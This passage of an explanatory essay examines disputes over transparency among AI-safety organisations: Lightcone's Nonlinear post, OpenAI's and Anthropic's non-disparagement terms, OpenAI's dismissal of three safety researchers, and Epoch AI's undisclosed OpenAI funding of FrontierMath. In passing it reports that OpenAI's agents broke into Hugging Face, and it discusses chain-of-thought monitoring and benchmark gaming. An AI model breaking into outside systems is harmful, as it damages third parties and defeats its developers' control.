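Pace interviewed 10 to 15 people, mostly under strict confidentiality, and read many documents. Habryka later estimated that Lightcone's staff spent about 1,000 hours on the work. The main sources were two former employees, called Alice and Chloe in Pace's post, who had lived and travelled with the founders. Pace published their accounts on 7 September 2023 as "Sharing Information About Nonlinear". They alleged that working at Nonlinear had left them isolated and financially dependent on the founders, and that they feared retaliation for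 saying so. Nonlinear denies mistreating them. Pace concluded that two of the founders, Woods and Emerson Spartz, were significantly responsible for the harm and for the employees' silence, and recommended that professional communities exclude them.

At the top of the post he warned that much of his information came from a search for negative material, not from an attempt at a balanced picture. He suggested that readers imagine how bad the worst credible findings from such a search would normally be, then change their opinion of Nonlinear only as far as his findings were worse or better than that. This is a sensible way to treat true stories chosen for their effect, but it is not much help with false ones, because a reader who makes the adjustment still assumes that each incident happened.

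Pace also disclosed that he would pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, for their courage and the time they had spent. Most large American newspapers forbid paying sources because it can create a conflict of interest.

### The week Nonlinear asked for

Less than a week before the publication date he had set with his sources, Pace told Nonlinear that he intended to publish. About 60 hours before publication, he spent three hours on a call with the founders, who told him that his list of concerns contained exaggerations and fabrications. They first saw a draft roughly 21 hours before publication, and it included further accusations. They asked for a week to assemble their evidence, and Pace and Habryka refused.

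Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, also obtained a draft the day before publication and warned that it contained falsehoods. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg disputed another claim and sent message records as evidence, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text. By then Nonlinear had threatened to sue Lightcone for defamation if it did not delay publication.

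Many readers found the threat worse than anything it responded to. One wrote that it reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98%. Habryka said he had taken it mostly for a bluff, since Nonlinear called its legal case unambiguous and he was fairly confident that it wasn't. He said he would have reacted differently to an email that admitted doubt about winning but explained that Nonlinear felt it had no other choice. He may well be right that Nonlinear was trying to intimidate Lightcone, but that doesn't establish whether the post was accurate.

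### The evidence Nonlinear published

Within days Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims in the post. Its full answer followed on 12 December, with an appendix of about 200 pages that drew on contracts, recordings and screenshots. Nonlinear complained, among other things, about how Pace had presented its side. After the call he had sent the founders a paraphrase of what they had told him, and he published it with Emerson Spartz's comment that it was a "good summary". According to Nonlinear, Pace left out the rest of what Spartz had written, which was that some points still needed clarification and that the draft was full of false claims. Readers therefore thought they had seen the whole defence and that Nonlinear accepted most of the facts.

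The documents settled some points better than others. Pace had counted about seven staff and interns, but Nonlinear listed 21 employees. Pace had also named Alice as the only person to go through Nonlinear's programme for starting new projects, but Nonlinear listed several others. Neither error did Nonlinear much harm, but Pace could have avoided both by asking a single question.

Pay is a more complicated example. Pace wrote that Nonlinear had verbally agreed to pay Chloe the equivalent of around $75,000 a year, but had given her only $1,000 a month plus living costs. Nonlinear produced a written agreement for exactly those lower terms, along with recordings of the job interviews. This answers the suggestion that nobody had written the terms down, but it does not show that the package was worth the roughly $70,000 Nonlinear claimed, since free flights and lodging are not the same as money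 an employee can spend or save.

Other disagreements still depend largely on whom one believes. Pace reported that the two employees could not live apart from the founders, whereas Nonlinear says that Alice lived elsewhere for about half of the four months she was employed, and that dozens of people could confirm this.

Nonlinear's reply also attacked the former employees' credibility, at length and in personal terms. An accused party has to be able to question whether its accusers are reliable, but anyone considering speaking to a future investigator would have learned from the reply that they might be attacked in the same way.

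### "Effective Aspersions" and Lightcone's answer

The most detailed criticism of Pace's procedure came from TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer and law student who had not heard of Nonlinear, Pace or Habryka before December 2023. He argued in "Effective Aspersions" that the community had excused conduct it would have condemned in the *New York Times*. Forum readers had praised Pace for his honesty in admitting to a six-month search for negative information, but TracingWoodgrains thought they would take the same admission from a newspaper as a sign of a slanted article.

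TracingWoodgrains's main argument was that only five people, the two employees and the three founders, had been present for most of the alarming events alleged. Lightcone could spend 1,000 hours interviewing others and still learn little about those events. It had questioned the founders about the full list of accusations for only three hours, with the publication date already fixed. He proposed a test based on accuracy instead of effort, under which someone is not ready to publish if they seem likely to receive new facts that contradict an important part of the story. He also pointed out that under American law a person who repeats a defamatory claim can be as liable as the person who first made it, even if the article names its source.

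Habryka responded that Lightcone could never have published under such a standard, and challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask experienced investigative reporters. They agreed on the wording of a hypothetical case, which TracingWoodgrains put to several journalists without revealing the real one, and three answered. Katie Herzog would have delayed. Jesse Singal thought it depended on whether the accused could support their objections, which they should be able to do fairly quickly, and warned against letting them postpone the article indefinitely. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* would have been very wary of promising sources a date, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done", but called the request for more time a matter of judgement. Three people are a tiny sample, and Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains. Still, none of them advised publishing on schedule, and Lewis identified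 an earlier mistake, the promise to the sources, which had made a week's delay so awkward.

TracingWoodgrains also found a precedent within the rationalist community. After accusations against a meetup organiser, a community panel had adopted the principle that an accused person should promptly learn of the accusations and be able to present evidence and propose witnesses. At the organiser's request, the panel omitted allegations it could not substantiate from its report. Habryka doubted that the panel's members would apply the principle to Nonlinear's case, although one of them told TracingWoodgrains that they stood by everything in the report.

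Habryka defended the post on Lightcone's behalf, saying that Pace had meant to bring evidence that was already circulating into the open, where Nonlinear could refute it, rather than to pass judgement. Pace said he would rather state publicly that he gave a terrible accusation a 25% chance of being true than keep quiet until he was 90% sure.

The case for publishing is stronger than TracingWoodgrains allowed. By his own account, the two former employees had been complaining to people in the movement since mid-2022 and had asked the Centre for Effective Altruism not to tell Nonlinear. The centre stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences, and Nonlinear had no chance to answer the charges. A public post at least gave it something to reply to. But Pace, who wrote "Sharing Information About Nonlinear", told professional communities to exclude the people it accused, so it is hard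 to see the post as a neutral airing of evidence. He needed to hear their defence before making that judgement.

### Accuracy against the safety of sources

The best argument for publishing quickly was the risk of retaliation against Alice and Chloe. Retaliation is probably easiest after the accused learn about an article but before it is published, because they can press a source to withdraw while nobody else is watching.

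Nonlinear answered that its former employees had been attacking it for a year and a half without suffering any retaliation. That is not entirely reassuring, because Woods had sent Alice messages that Pace read as an attempt to silence her. Nonlinear says that Woods was asking Alice to stop spreading falsehoods, and warning that Woods would otherwise have to tell her own side. But in Nonlinear's own paraphrase, Woods also said that the truth would end Alice's career. One commenter argued that Nonlinear was entitled to tell others what it honestly thought of a former employee, but should not have offered to keep quiet in return for her silence.

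The fear of retaliation was therefore reasonable, but it justified less haste than Lightcone thought. Pace could have asked months earlier how many people had worked at Nonlinear, who had been through its programme, and what contracts it used. None of these questions would have exposed a source, especially since Woods already knew he had heard complaints.

Nonlinear asked for a week's delay and then took three months to publish its full answer, so Lightcone had grounds to doubt that the delay would end after a week. But Woods posted screenshots about one disputed claim in the comments under the original post. Lightcone could have demanded documents on the most serious accusations within two or three days and left out any claims still in serious doubt. A plurality of voters in a forum poll nevertheless agreed with its decision not to wait.

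A commenter who had long urged critics to show their drafts to friendly organisations did not think people accused of mistreating their staff were owed this courtesy. He considered checking the accusations a separate obligation. Even an untrustworthy organisation that may not deserve courtesy can hold evidence needed for that check, such as the only copy of a contract.

Omega was in an easier position than Pace because it had not promised frightened employees a publication date and most of its evidence was public. Where it relied on confidential informants, it withheld details to protect them. This made it safe to share the draft, but gave Redwood and Conjecture few specifics to respond to. Pace published the details, so Nonlinear could contest them one by one, but its founders also knew who had spoken.

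### What the organisations did next

Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood, which investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents in 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, he acknowledged that the adversarial training project "went kind of surprisingly badly", which was close to Omega's view. Coefficient Giving has continued to fund Redwood, but this is only weak evidence that Omega's other criticisms were wrong, since Omega had complained that this funder was too close to Redwood to judge it impartially.

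Nonlinear decided not to sue. In December 2023 it said that its founders would no longer live with employees, that all its staff would work remotely, and that it would not use the same pay arrangement again. It maintained that the accusations were almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. A week after publishing his post, Pace had said he did not intend to investigate further, but he later said he would compare Nonlinear's evidence with the post and correct any inaccuracies. TracingWoodgrains wanted Lightcone to retract the post and apologise.

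One commenter suggested arbitration because Lightcone and Nonlinear were about equally powerful and either could probably afford the costs if it lost. But the movement was reluctant to bring in outsiders, and the commenter thought it would be hard to find an insider with the skill and time whom both sides would accept as neutral.

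## Agreements and dismissals that limit what lab staff can say

According to Pace, Woods expected Nonlinear and its staff not to speak badly of each other. OpenAI had put a harsher, one-sided version of this in writing. Until May 2024, it asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret, and it threatened to take away pay they had already earned if they refused.

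### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity, a stake in the company's future profits, which employees earned, or "vested", in stages. At most companies, employees who leave keep their vested equity. OpenAI's documents said that departing employees would keep theirs only if they signed another contract, called a general release, within 60 days.

The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade the signer to criticise OpenAI. A second term forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so former staff could usually sell their equity only when the company organised a sale, and its documents also allowed it to exclude them from these sales.

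Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future. He later told the *New York Times* that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

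The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper described them in *Vox*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the provision for cancelling equity "should never have been" in any of the company's documents. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*). He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *Vox* then published company papers from 2023 that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI power over departing employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he lied, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, but it made his ignorance harder to excuse.

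Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement term unless that term was mutual. The threat had worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees had 60 days to decide whether to sign and could not know that the company would never cancel their equity.

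In June, seven former and four current OpenAI employees were among those who signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, they asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, and not to retaliate against those who went public. Most of the current employees withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. It also said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company was still revising its employment contracts when a group of senators questioned it in July, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024).

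### Similar terms at Anthropic

Around the end of June 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had also asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied a few days later that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had recognised that this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June.

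Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against a former employee who wanted to raise safety concerns.

The companies differed mainly in what people lost by refusing to sign. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied such a term to vested equity. Departing employees who turned down its severance agreement gave up the money offered for signing, while those who turned down OpenAI's release risked losing pay for work they had already done. Anthropic's terms therefore put less pressure on people and probably covered fewer of them. Its remedy was narrower in one respect, because its promise not to enforce the terms mentioned safety concerns, but a former employee might want to criticise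 something else, such as how managers treated staff.

Neither company disclosed the practice until someone outside had exposed it. Anthropic says it began removing the terms a month before Habryka's post, soon after the reports about OpenAI. If it had announced this in June and told former staff that they were free to speak, it would have received credit for candour, and nobody would have had to rely on a rumour.

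### Why secret bans make silence uninformative

Outsiders judge a lab partly by whether its former staff criticise it. If several safety researchers leave and none of them complains, a funder or job-seeker will reasonably take some comfort from their silence. A secret ban on criticism weakens that evidence, because the researchers might have stayed silent even if they had complaints.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is reckless, and five of its safety researchers have left without speaking out. Each would have spoken out with probability 0.6 if the lab were reckless and 0.1 if it were sound, since even good employers have some staff who leave unhappy. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, if the lab is reckless, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it is sound. The donor's estimate that the lab is reckless should therefore fall to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.59),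 or about 2%.

But if the lab had bound all five to silence, they would have kept quiet in either case, and the estimate should have stayed at 50%. A donor who doesn't know about the ban will be 98% confident in the lab without good reason, while one who does will ignore the silence and look for other evidence.

Once people discover that such bans exist, they trust other labs less too. Suppose the donor now thinks there is a 20% chance that any given lab, sound or reckless, secretly imposes one on departing staff. The probability that all five researchers stay silent is then about 0.21 at a reckless lab (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) and 0.67 at a sound one (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.59). After five silences, the donor would put the chance that the lab is reckless at about 24% instead of 2%. A lab that never used these terms, and whose former staff are content, therefore loses much of the credit it deserved. The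 figures are invented, and real leavers talk to one another, so their silences aren't independent evidence, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Agreements that bar former employees from criticising a company also make their praise less valuable, because listeners cannot tell when it is sincere.

These agreements can also damage trust in the organisations that former staff join. Some LessWrong users responded to the news by asking former OpenAI staff to state whether they were free to criticise the company. Barnes, METR's founder, answered that she had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She had assumed it could not apply to true and reasonable statements, and had later sold her equity to limit conflicts of interest with METR's work. OpenAI had since emailed her to say it would release her from the term, but she was unsure whether the email was legally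 binding. Nothing suggests that the agreement changed what METR published. But readers of METR's early evaluations of OpenAI's models could not take the agreement into account, because they did not know that METR's founder had signed it. Secrecy terms in contracts between organisations cause a similar problem, as Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI later showed.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It first accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not identify the organisation (Common Dreams, *'Looks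 Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

All three had prominent roles in OpenAI's safety work. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work could keep up. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both had also pressed OpenAI to make sure people could still read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers had used this written reasoning to reconstruct the attack.

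Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with one person on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

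By Balesni's account, the investigators named that person, Ryan Greenblatt, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had contracted him to help interpret the records of the Hugging Face attack. He was also campaigning on a separate matter, having drafted a proposal that companies should avoid models with hidden reasoning, so it is too simple to say that OpenAI accused the researchers of leaking to METR. He denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

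The three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal on hidden reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own version. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

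Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. The company may have objected to what Wang did with the information, but it has not said so.

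OpenAI insists that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it claimed its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

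An outsider cannot settle this. A company may properly dismiss someone for passing on trade secrets, and it can have legal reasons for not describing the evidence. Korbak is right that disappearing messages are a common security precaution, but they also erase records that might have cleared him. The researchers' complaint about the process is easier to assess. If OpenAI gave them no written reasons, as they say, they had no specific charge to answer, whereas Nonlinear received a list of accusations.

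Many observers hold OpenAI's history against it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, and that the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also sent the board a memo about security. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

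Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not punish safety advocacy in general. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, that 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition for slower AI development. The company left nearly all of them alone. The narrower allegation, that it punished people who worked closely with outside safety groups, is still open.

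### The effect on those who stayed

The old exit agreements silenced former staff, but these dismissals may silence current staff without any contract, because employees who do not know which conversation got a colleague fired will avoid all conversations of that kind. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the matter, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account publicly. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An evaluator inside a lab relies on staff to tell it which records to ask for, so their fear could weaken an assessment even if the lab hands over every document it requests.

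OpenAI's research leaders replied that they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, bring in outside assessors as promised, and support open discussion with outside researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI would have endorsed these recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. To reassure its staff, it would have to do something hard to fake. Clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, which the letter also requested, would be a good start. OpenAI could also let an independent lawyer read the investigation file in confidence and publish the lawyer's answer to one question, whether contact with safety groups or safety advocacy contributed to the dismissals. Effective Ventures' inquiry disappointed its critics partly because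 nobody outside knew what the lawyers had been asked.

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut off METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, the terms restrict what at least one of them, Apollo Research, may publish from conversations with staff.

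### What the law now protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protected employees are those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

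The Californian act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to address the problem. It does not list private evaluators or journalists. A safety researcher who warns the attorney general therefore has clearer protection than one who tells METR the same thing, even if the company has invited METR in to investigate. The act would also be of little use to someone whose concern falls short of catastrophic danger, such as managers giving evaluators too little time.

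Thezvi reported that the alignment researcher Alex Turner called for whistleblower protections in a statement for a Senate hearing that autumn on AI agents out of their developers' control. On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left those warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

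## Epoch AI and the undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, to produce FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI models. The contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without OpenAI's permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions did not know that an AI company was funding the work or that it would own the questions.

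Epoch had close ties to the AI safety community. When it launched in 2022, Epoch said on the EA Forum that it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch's *Our funding*, Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.2 million by the end of 2024. So contributors to FrontierMath had some reason to think they were working for a charity that would use the problems they wrote to warn the public about what AI could do.

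### Why it matters who has seen the problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Its several hundred problems are original and unpublished, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a computer can mark it. The model may reason at length and run code before answering.

A high score shows mathematical ability only if the answers were not in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the problems itself, but its training data included the answers to another 20%. It will score 30%, and nobody can tell from the score alone which answers it worked out.

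A developer can also gain an advantage without training on the problems, by testing each experimental version of a model on them and keeping changes that raise the score. Eventually the model does better on these problems than on others of equal difficulty. Some LessWrong commenters worried about this more than about copied answers. A lab with its own copy of FrontierMath could test small experimental models as often as it liked, while a lab without one had to wait for Epoch to score its finished models.

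### How the funding became public

Epoch published its paper on FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model it said had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a footnote to a new version of the paper. The footnote did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

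In January 2025 a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many contributors still did not know about OpenAI's role. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid email and common online editing tools to prevent leaks. According to the contractor, most of the mathematicians assumed that only Epoch would hold the problems and run the tests.

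Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Six is a small share of the contributors, and Hong may have heard mainly from the unhappy ones, but their answers show that the information mattered to some people's decisions.

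Some people objected that contributors worried about AI had unknowingly helped OpenAI build more powerful models. The contractor added that people often accept lower pay from a charity than from a company. But one commenter guessed that the benefit of informing the world about AI's progress outweighed any help to OpenAI. Even if that is right, Epoch had taken the decision away from the contributors, who might have weighed the benefit differently.

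Epoch set out the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

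### A verbal promise and an unfinished holdout set

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the contractor on LessWrong that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters urged him to get this in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed to the benchmark doubted that a written agreement would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it, and developers sometimes train on test problems without noticing.

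Another commenter answered that breaking a written contract would carry more legal risk than breaking a verbal agreement if a whistleblower exposed the breach, which is a good reason to want a written one. But a ban on training, written or verbal, would still have let OpenAI use the problems to choose between experimental models.

Besiroglu also said there was a holdout set, a group of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which allowed Epoch to check the company's results independently. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on comparable held-out ones, the developer has probably gained from its access.

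But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that his team was still developing the holdout set. On 19 January, an EA Forum user, bruce, added this correction to a summary of the affair. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score honestly, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. He promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-out problems and that the test would be "airtight", as Montti reported in *Search Engine Journal*.

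Epoch's later statement described a weaker arrangement, in which OpenAI would receive the questions for all 50 problems and Epoch would withhold only the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called this the illusion of a holdout set, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. He was right that the arrangement would not stop a company determined to cheat, but withholding the solutions did offer some protection against OpenAI accidentally training on them.

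Romer also thought Glazer was naive to believe that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. He argued that a technology company, unlike the cheat in Cabral's model, may keep its customers after they discover the deception, because by then it dominates the market and they have no alternative. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had lied about o3, but his argument explains why a good reputation could not replace an independent test.

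### Epoch's apology and its fuller statement

Besiroglu apologised in a reply on LessWrong, admitting that Epoch had made a mistake and that its mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work. He explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the time of o3's launch, and said Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable condition. Epoch had told only some of them that an AI lab was funding the work, and had not named the lab. He promised to "strive to improve transparency wherever possible" in future, which left Epoch considerable discretion over what to disclose.

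In the fuller statement a few days later, Epoch conceded that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. This is compatible with Besiroglu's explanation, because the contract could still have barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. But it makes the contract a much weaker excuse. Epoch could have told every contributor this much, and many would probably have asked further questions.

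Epoch also said that before announcing the benchmark in November, it had asked for permission to name OpenAI, but that it received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. It therefore knew when it published the paper that readers would not learn who had funded the work. It could have delayed publication or written that it was not free to name its sponsor. Epoch admitted that when it named OpenAI in December, it failed to explain the company's ownership and access, but it gave no reason for the omission.

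The statement's promises were firmer than Besiroglu's. Epoch promised that all future contributors could learn about industry funding and data access before taking part, and that it would disclose both to the public without being asked. It also said it was contacting existing contributors individually. It did not promise to refuse contracts that gave one company exclusive access, or to require written limits on how that company used the data.

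Epoch also did not explain why some contributors had not been told about the sponsor. One LessWrong commenter suspected that Epoch knew some of them would refuse to work for OpenAI. The contractor suggested, more charitably, that the staff who recruited mathematicians might not have attended the meetings with OpenAI, or might not have thought about what the agreement meant for contributors. The first explanation would mean a serious failure of integrity, whereas better procedures might be enough to fix the problem the contractor described.

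### OpenAI's account and the first outside test

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had not yet answered a question from *Fortune* about this.

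Within days, Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1, and had not trained on the problems or anything derived from them. By his account, staff downloaded the benchmark long after they had finalised the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version they would announce. If this is accurate, OpenAI did not inflate o3's score by training on the answers or by using the benchmark to choose between experimental versions.

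Outsiders had only McAleese's word for this, though the dates make it more plausible. The contractor noted that mathematicians had begun writing the problems around September 2024, which left little time to use them before the December announcement. The contractor also accepted that, if McAleese was right, an earlier rumour in the LessWrong post that OpenAI had used the problems during development was misleading.

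Epoch tested o3 itself after OpenAI released it in April 2025. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, put the result at about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had claimed. The comparison was not exact, because OpenAI had used 180 problems from an early version of FrontierMath and Epoch used 290 from a later one. Epoch suggested in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might also have given the model more computing time or better supporting software. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed.

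The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cheated. If o3 had memorised the answers, the released version would probably have kept much of the advantage. The result counts in Epoch's favour, because Epoch published a figure that embarrassed a company it was still working for. The test also shows that Romer was too pessimistic in predicting that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment. But it was not as secure as Glazer had promised, since OpenAI owned the problems and had seen the questions.

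### Whether Epoch kept its promises

Epoch has since been much more open with the public. Its main results pages for FrontierMath state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch used OpenAI's money to commission Tier 4, a further set of 50 exceptionally hard problems, and described the access terms in detail. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists 290 unpublished problems in the original set, Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has all of these problems and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20 problems and their solutions.

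Those 20 problems are a holdout set, stricter than the one Epoch described in January 2025. Epoch has reported separate scores for the two groups of problems, as it did for an earlier OpenAI model in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| OpenAI model and problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
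| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had memorised solutions should score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tier 4, both models scored lower on those problems. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on them, but the other group had only 53 problems, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Epoch did not consider either of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. A holdout of 20 problems is too small to reveal a modest advantage, and the held-out problems may be easier. Still, the results give no sign of large-scale cheating, and nobody could have made this comparison in December 2024.

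Epoch has also become more involved in OpenAI's tests. It had no part in the company's evaluation of o3, but it graded 16 of OpenAI's later runs of ChatGPT Agent, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*.

Epoch's dealings with xAI suggest that the change extended beyond its work with OpenAI. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement. Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and noted that technical faults had affected eight of the 48 problems.

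Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems that Epoch developed independently and, unlike the earlier benchmark, owns outright. Epoch has ended exclusive access for the new benchmark by letting anyone buy the programs that check proposed solutions, although OpenAI, already a customer, was the only buyer when the project launched in July 2026.

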